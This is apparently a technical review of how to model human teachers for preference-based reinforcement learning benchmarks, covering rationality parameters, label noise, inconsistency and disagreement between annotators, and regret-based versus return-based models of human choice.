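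Freedman and colleagues state this as a theorem. If a teacher picks the better of two items with probability P, then ln(P/(1 − P)) equals β times the gap between the items. Dividing by the gap gives β. When the gap is unknown, the researcher can still compare teachers by asking them all about the same pair. A teacher who is right 95% of the time on a pair has 2.1 times the β of one who is right 80% of the time, whatever the gap.

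Freedman and colleagues tested the procedure in simulation with two teachers whose true values were 0.01 and 1. After 1,000 steps of random actions and questions, they rescaled the estimates so that the larger one equalled 1. The mean squared error over 100 simulations was 0.061, which they call accurate. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, which is small enough to tell a careful teacher from a random one but too large to distinguish two fairly careful ones.

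The ambiguity is harmless for labels on a single task because only the product of β and the gap affects the answers. It becomes a problem when someone reuses a fitted β on a task with a different reward scale. Dividing each task's rewards by their typical spread would prevent this if people are equally reliable on both tasks after the division, which only human data can confirm.

Demonstrations also leave the reward ambiguous, even when β is known. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's behaviour determines the reward only up to two kinds of change. The first, potential shaping, adds a bonus when the agent enters a promising state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. The second, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Many combinations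 of reward and β will therefore fit the same demonstrations equally well.

Researchers can avoid the problem by telling participants what the reward is, measuring people's behaviour with a reference value function, or leaving out the reward and predicting the feedback directly.

### Telling people the reward

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that estimating β requires a calibration reward. This is a reward function that the researcher gives to participants, who then provide feedback as if they wanted what it rewards. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, used this method to fit β separately for three kinds of feedback:

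- In a demonstration, the person steers the agent. The probability of each action rises with β times the action's value, meaning the reward it brings now and later.
- In a comparison, the person picks one of two recorded paths according to the Bradley-Terry formula.
- In an emergency stop, the person sees the agent's planned path and chooses the step at which to halt it. The probability of each stopping point rises with β times the reward collected up to then.

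The agent moved on a ten-by-ten grid of coloured squares, and the reward function gave a value to each of four colours. In simulation, the researchers took five pieces of feedback for each of four calibration rewards and found the β that made this feedback most probable. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback. They compared the fitted β with a default of β = 1 and with the true β. When the simulated person was very unreliable, the fitted value led to much better inferences than the default and did almost as well as the true value.

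Overestimating the person's reliability, β, did serious damage, while underestimating it did little. Suppose someone mistakenly picks the worse of two paths whose true rewards differ by 2. Under the true reward, a learner that assumes β = 0.2 gives this answer a probability of 40%. With β = 1 the probability is 12%, and with β = 5 it is about 1 in 22,000. A learner that assumes too high a β can therefore nearly rule out the right reward after one mistake. If the assumed β is too low, the learner draws weaker conclusions from each answer, but they still tend to favor the right reward. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing low when no good estimate of β is available. Whether this advice applies depends on the learner's purpose, because underestimating β hardly affected how well the agent performed with the inferred reward but made the reward values themselves less accurate.

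This result concerns the β that a learning algorithm assumes about its teacher, whereas the β in a simulated teacher controls how noisy the labels are. Setting it too high makes the labels cleaner than people's and can hide an algorithm's sensitivity to noise, while setting it too low can favour algorithms built to withstand more noise than people produce. The experiments do not show which error would distort a benchmark more.

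Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people whose errors did not follow the Boltzmann formula. Fitting β helped with demonstrators who gave too little weight to future rewards and with those who cared mainly about the single best moment. When a demonstrator had both biases, the agent missed an average of 0.37 of the achievable reward (its regret) with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. Fitting β brought no improvement for simulated demonstrators who overestimated their chances of good outcomes. The best-fitting β varied widely between reward functions, so a value calibrated on some rewards did not carry over to the rest.

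The user study had only seven participants. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which they could see on the screen. The researchers fitted β to the feedback on four of the rewards and tested the inference on the fifth, holding out each reward in turn, which gave 35 trials. They deliberately made demonstrations difficult by having the agent move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction unless the person pressed a key. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed how many steps each path spent on each colour.

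Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), on which people were nearly perfect. The clearest gain came when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), because it could use the fitted values to weigh each kind by its reliability. Each participant contributed five trials, so if the statistical test treated all 35 trials as independent, the evidence is weaker than these p-values suggest. The study did not test emergency stops with people.

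Telling people the reward fixes its scale, but the fitted β then measures how well they apply a formula they were given. In this study, a participant could answer a comparison by multiplying and adding the numbers on the screen. People who watch a video of a robot have no such numbers, so they will probably make more errors, and different kinds of errors. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be difficult to get people to adopt a given reward function in other settings. As an alternative, they mention averaging the likelihood over all plausible rewards, in which case the scale comes from the researcher's assumptions about how large rewards can be.

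### Using a reference value function

Most existing logs come from people who received a written instruction and no reward function. The researcher can still supply the scale by assuming that people wanted what the benchmark's reward function measures. For comparisons, the researcher only needs to look up the returns. For feedback on single moments, it is more useful to have a value function, which gives the total reward a good policy is expected to collect from each state onward. For example, *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) trained a value function on the task reward to model when people take control of a robot, as a later section describes.

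This method works on old logs and keeps the ground-truth reward for scoring, but it counts every disagreement with the reward function as a mistake, including cases like the flipped ant in AntMaze. If such cases make up one pair in ten, the fitted mistake rate will be near 0.1. The simulated teacher will then have the right error rate but produce the wrong training data, because it scatters its wrong labels over all kinds of pairs. An algorithm can average out scattered errors by collecting more labels, whereas more human labels would only strengthen its learned avoidance of flipping over.

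### Predicting the feedback itself

The most flexible approach is to train a network to predict the feedback a person gave from the behaviour they saw, without assuming anything about what people want. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) did this with real-time scores. While an agent played a game, a person rated its current behaviour on a continuous scale by moving the mouse over a window. The system shifted each score back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time, turned it into a reward, and added it to the game's own reward.

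A separate network learned to predict the person's score from the game's state and the agent's action. Training minimized the squared difference between predicted and actual scores. To keep the network from memorizing the training data, the researchers held out one trajectory in five and used the error on these to decide when to stop training. The person gave scores for ten minutes, and the network then supplied them for another ten.

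In the study, 50 adults with no training in the tasks or algorithms served as trainers. On a simple bowling game, all methods performed about equally well. In the other two games, the agent had to find a treasure or catch an opponent in a maze. Its success rate in these games was up to 30% higher than that of the same reinforcement-learning algorithm without human feedback. Averaged over all 50 trainers, it was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of Deep TAMER, an earlier method for learning from real-time ratings that the researchers had adapted to these games.

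These figures show that the whole system works, but they are weak evidence that the network accurately reproduces the person's feedback, because the agent had already learned from ten minutes of real feedback before the network replaced the person. Zhang and colleagues checked the network's predictions on unseen trajectories and judged them to be effective feedback, but gave no error rate. They used the network only to continue training the agent that the same person had begun training, and did not compare algorithms with it, so GUIDE provides no evidence on whether such a network would rank algorithms as people do.

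A network trained with squared error also fails to reproduce the noise in a person's feedback, because it learns to predict their average rating. If a person rates the same situation 0.2 on one occasion and 0.8 on another, the network learns to rate it 0.5 every time. A network that learns a probability for each possible answer can reproduce this variation, because the simulated teacher can draw its answers at random from those probabilities.

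A flexible teacher model does not necessarily predict an individual's feedback accurately. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives a language model examples of one evaluator's earlier judgments and has it predict the next ones. The examples raised the average score only slightly, from 0.452 to 0.480 for judgments of harmlessness and from 0.496 to 0.510 for helpfulness, where random guessing would score 0.333. These were judgments of text, and ratings of a robot's movements may be easier or harder to predict.

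In a benchmark, such a network might also have to label behaviour unlike any in the log it learned from, because each algorithm under test produces its own behaviour and a good one may soon do things that no participant rated. A teacher with a reward function can label new behaviour by calculating its return, but a network has to extrapolate. If it extrapolates well for one algorithm's behaviour and badly for another's, it can change their ranking for reasons that have nothing to do with people.

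### Scoring agents without a ground-truth reward

When a teacher model predicts feedback directly instead of from a reward, the benchmark has no ground-truth reward for scoring the trained agents. The fitted network could score them instead, as in the language-model work with the Gemini-based teacher, but an algorithm then scores higher by finding behaviour that the network overrates. The benchmark would not show if a real person disliked that behaviour.

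Scoring the agent by the task's own measure of success avoids this circularity. Zhang and colleagues could do this because their maze games have a clear goal, such as reaching the treasure. But the network imitates people who may have valued other things as well, so an agent that learns their preferences perfectly can still lose points. Ghosal and colleagues avoided this conflict by asking participants to pursue the same reward that they later used as the score.

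The remaining option is to show the trained agents to new human judges. This measures what people want more directly than either alternative, and it needs far fewer answers than training every agent on human labels. But people would have to judge again for every new algorithm.

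## Can a fitted model reproduce human label noise and inconsistency?

A fitted teacher can reproduce human errors only if the log shows which pairs people got wrong and who gave each answer. An overall error rate is not enough, because two teachers who both mislabel 20% of pairs can affect an algorithm very differently. One may mislabel pairs that are nearly equal, while the other misses something important in the video. If the log doesn't identify who gave each answer, researchers also can't tell whether people changed their minds or disagreed with each other.

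### Three shapes of error

SimTeacher's mistake step produces constant flips, and its choice step produces close-call errors, which occur on nearly equal clips. Feature-dependent errors depend on what the clips show. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who had compared videos of a robot arm moving cans. One had not noticed a can bumping the table, and several pointed out that a video doesn't show contact force. Someone who misses a bump or can't see the force can get a pair wrong even when the gap in return is large.

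Errors on close calls cause little trouble for a learner that uses the Bradley-Terry formula, because the formula accounts for them. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational teacher with β = 1 compares three clips with returns of 0, 2 and 4. It picks the middle clip over the worst with odds of 7.4 to 1, the best over the middle with the same odds, and the best over the worst with odds of 7.4 × 7.4, or about 55 to 1. Odds always multiply like this under the formula, so with enough answers the learner recovers the right reward differences.

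A teacher that reverses a constant 10% of otherwise perfect answers does not fit this pattern. Its odds of answering correctly are 9 to 1 on all three pairs, but the formula requires 81 to 1 on the widest, so no reward function produces such answers. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting reward function predicts 84% correct answers on the two narrow pairs and 96% on the wide one, when the true figure is 90% for each. The learner still ranks the clips correctly but misjudges the distances between them.

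Wrong labels are easier to spot on easy pairs than on close ones. During training, the loss on a label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave it. If the model is 99.9% sure of an answer and the label contradicts it, the loss is 6.9. If the model is only 55% sure, the loss is 0.8. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to filter labels. Its algorithm, also called RIME, discards labels whose loss exceeds a moving threshold, but reverses those to which the reward model gave a probability below 1 in 1,000. Averaged over five constant rates of label flipping, it scored 838 against PEBBLE's 692 on a two-legged walker and 416 against 209 on a four-legged one, but did no better on a running robot (602 against 605).

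### Noise that depends on the clips

Filters like RIME's may fail if people's errors are not constant flips. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a noise function N(A, B), the probability that the teacher mislabels a given pair. If P_o is the oracle's probability of preferring one clip to the other, the noisy teacher's probability is

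$$P(A \succ B) = \big(1-N(A,B)\big)\,P_o(A \succ B) + N(A,B)\,P_o(B \succ A)$$

B-Pref's Mistake teacher is the special case in which N is the same for every pair. Li and colleagues compared it with several alternatives:

| Noise type | Pairs most likely to get a wrong label |
|---|---|
| Distance | Clips with similar recorded states and actions |
| VAE | Clips that look similar after a neural network has compressed them |
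| Magnitude | Clips that differ greatly in a chosen feature, such as the force at the robot's joints |
| Margin | Clips to which the learner's current reward model gives nearly equal returns |
| Hybrid | A weighted mix of margin and one of the types above |
| Adversarial | Clips on which the reward model already leans towards the wrong answer |

Margin noise resembles close-call errors but is much harsher. A Boltzmann-rational teacher gets a close pair wrong at most half the time, so repeated answers eventually favour the better clip, whereas the margin teacher always gets the closest pairs wrong. It also selects those pairs using the learner's reward model, which no person can see.

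The experiments covered three walking or running tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of labels wrong and five runs per setting. On the walking and running tasks with 10% noise, RIME scored lower with feature-dependent noise than with constant flips in 20 of 24 comparisons. Some of these differences were tiny, such as 642 against 652, where scores varied by more than 60 points between runs. With 20% noise, RIME scored lower in 11 of 24 comparisons. The hybrids were often the most damaging, but the magnitude hybrid's effect may be exaggerated because the researchers tried several weights and reported the one they considered best for each task and noise level.

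Li and colleagues then ran PEBBLE and two algorithms that build on it, SURF and RUNE. None of the three has a noise filter. SURF adds labels that its own reward model predicts, and RUNE rewards the agent for exploring where its reward models disagree. The table gives all three algorithms' average final returns on the running robot with 30% of labels wrong.

| Noise type | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
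|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant flips | 473 | 466 | 456 | 201 |
| Distance | 381 | 399 | 437 | 158 |
| Magnitude | 440 | 307 | 370 | 206 |
| Margin | 182 | 322 | 413 | 213 |
| Distance and margin hybrid | 295 | 514 | 353 | 195 |

RIME is roughly tied with the top methods under constant flips but ranks last under margin noise. Kendall's τ between the two rankings is −0.33, though the top three are too close under constant flips for their order to mean much. On the two-legged walker, the effect is reversed. With 30% noise, PEBBLE beats RIME under constant flips (535 to 363) but loses to it under margin noise (280 to 498).

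RIME was the only noise-robust method in the study, and the evidence that it lost its advantage under feature-dependent noise is mixed. Li and colleagues report that it was not the best method in 94% of cases on the running robot, 63% on the two-legged walker and 56% on the four-legged one. The final returns they publish show a weaker effect. Across seven feature-dependent noise types and four noise levels, another method scored higher in 24 of 28 cases on the running robot, 13 of 28 on the two-legged walker and 8 of 28 on the four-legged one. Overall, RIME scored highest in 39 of these 84 cases, compared with 6 of 12 with constant flips, so its record hardly changed. But it clearly did worse on the running robot, which is enough to show that the type of noise can affect a benchmark's ranking.

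Li and colleagues wrote the noise functions by hand, so none of this noise came from people, and they leave user studies for later. The only errors they did not design came from Qwen 2.5 VL, a family of models that process images and text, which they used to compare pictures. On a pole-balancing task, the smallest model mislabelled 46% of pairs, mostly those in which the pole stood at nearly the same angle. An agent trained on its labels scored −201, where zero is best, while one trained on labels flipped at a constant rate of 46% scored −2,237. The larger models made fewer errors, and agents trained on their labels did worse than agents trained with constant-rate flips, but each of those results comes from a single run. No agent learned a harder football task from any of the models' labels.

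Measuring which kinds of errors people make could improve reward learning. Li and colleagues showed on the two-legged walker that RIME performs better when it is given the information that the teacher confuses similar clips and how often, because it can then ignore the most suspect labels. A researcher could estimate this error pattern for people by fitting N to a human log, with the distance between clips, their return gap and the visibility of key events as inputs. As with the simpler models, the fit would treat any difference between people's goals and the benchmark's reward as an error.

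### How often do people contradict themselves or each other?

Researchers measure disagreement between people by showing them the same pairs. To measure one person's inconsistency, they repeat a question later or look for intransitive choices, where someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), a paper on judgments of text, notes that looking for such cycles saves the annotator the time of judging repeated items. It also warns that a cycle may arise because the person judged two of the pairs on grammar and the third on fluency.

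Someone who chooses at random produces a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in 25% of triples, and someone with a clear ranking who reverses 10% of answers does so in 9%. But a cycle can be detected only if the log contains all three pairs. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people each compared 50 pairs per task from a pool of 100 robot clips. If the pairs were random, only about one person in six would have judged a complete triple on a given task.

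Lyu and colleagues repeated questions about robot clips. In their main study, 42 people judged 105 pairs each, some with an ordinary side-by-side display and some with one that marked collisions and other key moments. The average consistency score was 0.79 with the ordinary display and 0.89 with the aided one. If the score is the share of repeated pairs that got the same answer, 0.79 corresponds to slips on about 12% of answers, because two answers match when neither is a slip or both are (0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79). The aided display would reduce this to about 6%. After an inconsistent answer, it also reminded people to stay attentive. A simulated teacher fitted to these answers therefore reproduces the effects of the interface as well as the person.

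The study provides weaker evidence about how individuals differ. The aided system repeated one pair after the first 15 pairs and then one after every ten, so each person saw nine or ten repeats. With so few repeats, scores around 0.79 would have a standard deviation of about 0.13 even if everyone were equally consistent. The reported standard deviation for the ordinary display is 0.15, so if that display used the same schedule, most of the spread could be due to chance.

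People were less consistent when they judged language-model answers for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same side in 68% of them. They chose the same side in 17 of the 29 comparisons where their first preference had been slight, and in 34 of the other 46. Errors on close calls would produce this pattern, but the numbers are small, and people also changed their answers in about a quarter of the comparisons where their first preference had been stronger.

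There is less evidence on how much people disagree about clips. For *AlignDiff* (2023), three annotators labelled the same 100 pairs of videos. They agreed well on most attributes of the movement but less on how human it looked, even though ties were not counted. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023), most, but not all, of five labellers' preferences between robot-hand policies matched the group's. However, each labeller saw a different random sample of clips, which may explain part of the disagreement. Metcalf and colleagues' crowd agreed only slightly more than chance in the first round, which could mean either that people had different tastes or that they were guessing.

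Repeating a question also fails to reveal errors that a person makes every time. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to label clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function written by experts, yet RIME learned consecutive backflips from 100 of these labels. On other tasks, its performance had fallen sharply when each label had a 30% chance of being flipped. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the students' labels were probably more systematic than random flips, perhaps because the students had their own idea of a good backflip.

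In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) give examples in which most of their five volunteers preferred the robot clip with the lower return because the other clip looked clumsy. The volunteers could see each clip's return on the screen, so they had not simply misjudged it. Seeing the return may also have brought their other answers closer to the reward function, so labels collected this way are a poor basis for estimating how people label ordinary video.

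### Why pooled answers hide the difference

Suppose Ana always prefers the faster of two robots and Ben always prefers the slower one, so each answers a repeated question the same way. Two other people, Cleo and Dan, ignore the clips and answer by tossing a coin.

| | Ana and Ben | Cleo and Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Faster robot chosen, both people's answers pooled | 50% | 50% |
| β fitted to the pooled answers, with speed as the reward | 0 | 0 |
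| Same person gives the same answer twice | 100% | 50% |
| The two people agree | 0% | 50% |
| Triples of clips with a cycle | 0% | 25% |

Pooling the answers produces the same random teacher for both pairs of people. An algorithm would learn nothing from that teacher, but it could learn from either Ana or Ben alone.

The problem also arises with less extreme disagreement. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes annotators who never choose at random. Each adds a personal bias to the true value of each option and picks the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal, the share of annotators who prefer A to B follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The formula also follows if the value of each option is fixed and the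 comparison itself is random. A β fitted to pooled answers may therefore measure how much people differ, how carelessly they answer, or both, and researchers could not tell which even from a perfect fit.

This can affect the ranking of algorithms. A benchmark might compare an algorithm that learns one reward for everybody with one that learns a separate reward for each user. If all the simulated users are copies of the pooled teacher, they have the same preferences, so the per-user algorithm gains nothing from splitting its data between them. If the users differ like Ana and Ben, the per-user algorithm can satisfy both, while the single-reward algorithm can satisfy at most one.

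### What a fitted teacher must contain

To reproduce both inconsistency and disagreement, a researcher has to fit separate parameters for each person or fit a population from which to draw simulated people. Those parameters should include what each person values as well as how often they make mistakes, since changing the error rate can't turn one person's preferences into another's. In either case, the benchmark should choose one person at the start of a training run and keep that person throughout, because drawing a new person for every question would recreate a teacher fitted to everyone's pooled answers.

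Fitting each person separately takes more answers than most people give. In the earlier example, the standard error of β was about 0.25 with 100 answers at a return gap of 1. With the 50 answers per person in *PAWS*, it would be 0.35, so a true β of 1.39 could easily produce an estimate between 0.7 and 2.1. Estimating the mistake rate as well requires easy pairs, and 100 of those would estimate a rate of 10% only to within about 6 percentage points. Measuring someone's consistency to within 10 points takes about 60 repeated questions if the true figure is 80%. A few hundred comparisons per person, including several dozen repeats, is therefore a reasonable minimum for estimating β and a mistake rate. Estimating personal values takes more, because people may care about many features. Lyu and colleagues' participants mentioned 11, from collisions to smoothness, and 105 answers would leave fewer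 than ten for each weight.

A population model makes better use of short logs. It assumes that people's parameters come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution's average and spread from everyone's answers, and pulls each person's estimate towards the average, more strongly when the estimate is uncertain. Suppose the average β is 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.35 across people. If one person's 50 answers suggest β = 2.1 with a standard error of 0.35, the model's estimate for that person is 1.75, halfway between the two values, because the standard error equals the population's standard deviation. For a benchmark, the spread matters more than any individual's value, and estimating it takes many people. Even with perfect individual estimates, the standard error of the spread would be about 24% of the spread itself with ten people and 10% with fifty.

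In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of what people want a robot to do in everyday situations, ten participants all judged the same 1,800 scenarios and repeated 20 of them. The shared scenarios show how much people disagree with each other, and the repeats show how inconsistent each person is. Giving a model 20 of a participant's answers as examples improved its predictions of that person's other answers. Personality questionnaires were a less reliable guide. People with similar trust in robots tended to want similar actions, but people with similar levels of conscientiousness tended to want different ones. These patterns could be due to chance, since there were only ten participants. A researcher who wants a realistic population of simulated teachers would do better to fit it to people's answers than to their personality scores.

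## Are people myopic when they compare clips, or do they judge something else?

A myopic teacher can be perfectly reliable and still disagree with the reward function, because it judges clips by a different standard. B-Pref assumes that people give extra weight to the end of a clip. The best human evidence comes from a simple delivery game, where people's choices instead depended on both the reward the vehicle collected and where it was when the clip ended. Researchers could also change how people judged clips by showing them different information on the screen or teaching them differently.

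### What B-Pref assumes

Lee and colleagues based their discount factor γ on the idea that people may remember the end of a clip best, but they report no experiment in which people judged clips this way. Cheng and colleagues later used the same myopic teacher in their simulations.

The obvious test, comparing clips with the same rewards in a different order, would not show whether people forget the beginning of a clip or think about what comes after it. If one clip showed a robot stumbling and then running, and the other showed it running and then stumbling, people would probably favour the one that ends well. They might do so because they had forgotten the beginning, or because a robot that finishes at full speed is in a better position to keep running.

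Myopia can also have the opposite meaning. In economics, a myopic person gives too little weight to the distant future, which in a clip would mean discounting the later steps. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this kind of discounting in the formulas in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), counting the first step in full. They add that people do not normally discount the future by a constant factor per step, so a discount curve with a single γ may have the wrong shape whether it discounts earlier or later steps. A later section discusses people who act myopically when they demonstrate a task.

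### Judging by regret

Most reward-learning algorithms assume that people compare the returns of two clips. Knox and colleagues call this the partial-return model, because a clip shows only part of an episode. They propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, which is how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

The definition uses the value of a state, V*, which is the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from that state onward. When actions have predictable results, the regret of clip A is

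$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R(A) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

The first term is what the agent could have achieved when the clip began. The bracket contains what it collected during the clip plus what it can still achieve afterwards. Regret is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise. The choice formula keeps its usual shape, with regret in place of return:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(B)-\text{regret}(A))}}$$

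Suppose a van gets a reward of −1 for every step and starts ten steps from its destination, so its starting position has a value of −10. In clip A it drives three steps towards the destination, and in clip B it drives three steps away.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the start | −10 | −10 |
| Return | −3 | −3 |
| Value of the end | −7 | −13 |
| Regret | −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0 | −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6 |

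The returns are equal, so the return model predicts that people pick each clip half the time. The regret model predicts that they pick clip A 99.8% of the time. Clip B's regret of 6 consists of the three wasted steps and the three steps needed to undo them.

When luck affects the outcome, the general definition of regret adds up how much lower each action's expected return was than that of the best action available. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high return but also positive regret, because buying a ticket is normally a bad bet.

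The regret model could also explain some of the disagreements between people and oracles. The person who rejected the flipped ant in AntMaze may have wanted exactly what the reward function measures, and noticed that an ant on its back would get no closer to the goal. The contractors who gave an Enduro driver credit for approaching the next car may have been counting the points the driver was about to earn. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

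### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues compared the two models in a game where a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, or 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either ends the episode.

Participants recruited online learned these amounts as sums of money and practised driving the van. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, each usually three moves long. The researchers kept 50 of the 143 participants, after removing 58 who did poorly on a quiz about the game and 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The final log contains 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs.

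The researchers knew the reward function, so they could calculate the return and regret of every clip. Each model had only one number to fit, a scale factor that does the same job as β. They fitted it to nine-tenths of the answers, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every answer. The table shows the mean loss, where lower is better.

| Model | Mean loss on held-out answers |
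|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.693 |
| Return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Separate weights for start value, return and end value | 0.548 |

The regret model predicted people's choices better than the return model did, but neither was very accurate. The regret model's loss of 0.573 is what a model would get by giving every recorded answer a probability of 56%, and the return model's loss of 0.620 corresponds to 54%. Ties explain part of this low accuracy, because no model of this kind can do better than guessing on them. Comparing both models with the three-weight model is more useful. The return model achieved half of the three-weight model's improvement over guessing, and the regret model achieved 83%.

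With the weight on return scaled to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 on the end value and −0.53 on the start value. The regret model requires 1 and −1, while the return model requires 0 for both. Participants therefore counted the van's final position almost as heavily as the reward it had collected. They made only about half the allowance for its starting position that the regret model predicts, so they partly held a bad starting position against a clip.

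Knox and colleagues also fitted a constant chance of answering at random, like the one Christiano and colleagues assumed. It improved none of the models. This may be because they had excluded anyone who got even one obvious sheep pair wrong.

The choice of clips probably makes the difference between the models look larger than it would be in a typical benchmark. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. Their clips were also only three moves long, compared with 25 or 50 steps in B-Pref, which leaves little time to collect reward and makes the final position matter a lot. When Knox and colleagues varied clip length in simulation, the advantage of learning from regret had largely disappeared at 20 steps.

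### What the two models learn

Knox and colleagues then hid the reward function and tried to recover it from the human answers, assuming either the return model or the regret model. They scored each learned reward by the driving it produced, with 0 for random and 1 for optimal, and called scores above 0.9 near-optimal.

With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, and the regret model scored higher in all but three cases. With about 90 answers or fewer, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. But when the researchers applied the learned rewards to 100 other maps, they found no significant difference between the models.

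For the return model to do this well, the researchers also had to collect extra answers about pairs in which one clip ended before the other. From the first 1,437 answers alone, it learned a reward that led to a score of −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model's reward led to 0.999.

The reason is that the return model is not always identifiable, meaning that even unlimited answers about every possible pair of clips would sometimes fail to reveal which policies are best. Knox and colleagues prove this, and they also prove that the regret model is always identifiable.

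Suppose the true reward is −1 per move, and a learner considers adding 2 to make it +1. The return of every three-move clip rises by 6, so the difference between any two such clips stays the same, and so do the return teacher's answers. But the best policy changes from driving to the destination as quickly as possible to driving around forever. A regret teacher's answers would differ between the two rewards, because driving away from the destination is a mistake only under the first. Clips that end early also help the return model distinguish the rewards, provided the learner assumes that the van earns nothing after an episode ends.

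Gambles cause a similar problem when the return teacher makes no errors. Suppose a safe action earns nothing and a risky one has equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The risk is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. The return teacher prefers winning to safety and safety to losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, so its answers can't show which action is better. A regret teacher prefers the better decision even when it turns out badly.

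In the third case, each clip has only one step, so the return teacher's answers contain no information about how much future rewards should count. The proof for the regret model assumes unlimited answers and exact values of regret, so it does not guarantee good results from a few hundred labels on a robot.

In a simulated experiment on 100 randomly generated maps, Knox and colleagues used the regret and return models as teachers and trained both kinds of learner on each teacher's labels. The regret learner did best of all with the regret teacher, but with the return teacher it did worse than the return learner. B-Pref's teachers all compare returns, with or without a discount, so if people judge more by regret, the benchmark could favour the wrong learner on tasks like this one.

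### How concern for the ending can look like myopia

A researcher who fits only γ may mistake people's concern about where a clip ends for myopia. This follows from the formulas, but no experiment described here has tested it with people.

Suppose a walking robot earns reward for its speed. In clip C it speeds up, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3. In clip D it slows down, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Both clips start from equally good positions and have a return of 6. But the robot ends C in full stride and ends D off balance, so C's final state is worth 1.4 more in future reward than D's. A person who follows the regret model picks C 80% of the time, even though they weight every step equally.

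Now suppose the researcher fixes β at 1 and fits γ to this person's answers. The discounted sums are γ² + 2γ + 3 for C and 3γ² + 2γ + 1 for D, so the gap is 2(1 − γ²). The gap must be 1.4 to reproduce the 80%, so γ ≈ 0.55. The fitted teacher looks severely myopic because it gives the first step only 30% of the weight of the last.

Both teachers give the same answers about C and D but different answers about other pairs. In clip E, for example, the robot earns rewards of 1, 2 and 3 by lunging forward but is toppling over at the end, so its final state is worth 5 less than D's.

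| Pair | Fitted myopic teacher (γ = 0.55) | Person who judges by regret |
|---|---|---|
| C against D | C, 80% | C, 80% |
| E against D | E, 80% | E, 0.7% |
| Van driving towards its destination against van driving away | Towards, 50% | Towards, 99.8% |

The myopic teacher favors the lunge because it happens late in the clip. It also has no preference between the two vans, because every step has the same reward and the clips' totals are equal however the steps are weighted. An algorithm trained by this teacher could learn to lunge and fall, which the person would almost always have rejected.

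To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher needs pairs like the last two and a teacher model with both γ and a weight on the end value. Knox and colleagues' log is a poor test of B-Pref's kind of myopia, because with γ = 0.9 the first of three moves still gets 81% of the weight of the last. Their result shows that people cared about where the van ended up, but it doesn't show that they gave every move equal weight.

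The extra weight also requires an estimate of each state's value, which is easy to calculate on a small grid but difficult for a robot task. B-Pref already trains an agent on the ground-truth reward to calculate its normalized return, and a value function learned by that agent could provide the estimates. Any errors in those estimates would carry over to the teacher.

### The interface changes how people judge

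Even a teacher that fits one log well may fail to describe people who answer under different conditions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), used the delivery game to test whether they could move people towards either the return model or the regret model. They taught all participants the same reward function, assigned them to groups at random, and tried three methods:

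- **Display.** While people compared two clips, the screen showed the return or the regret of each one. Nobody told them to use these numbers. The two groups had 39 and 43 people, and a control group of 42 saw only the clips.
- **Training.** People learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it. Each group had ten people, including the control group.
- **Wording.** Only the question changed. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other two answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people.

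The researchers also ran a version of the training experiment in which people learned the rule in the delivery game and then judged clips from a spaceship game with different rewards. The table shows how often people's answers matched an error-free version of each model. In each cell, the first number is for the control group and the second is for the group the researchers tried to move towards that model.

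| Method | Match with return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Display | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
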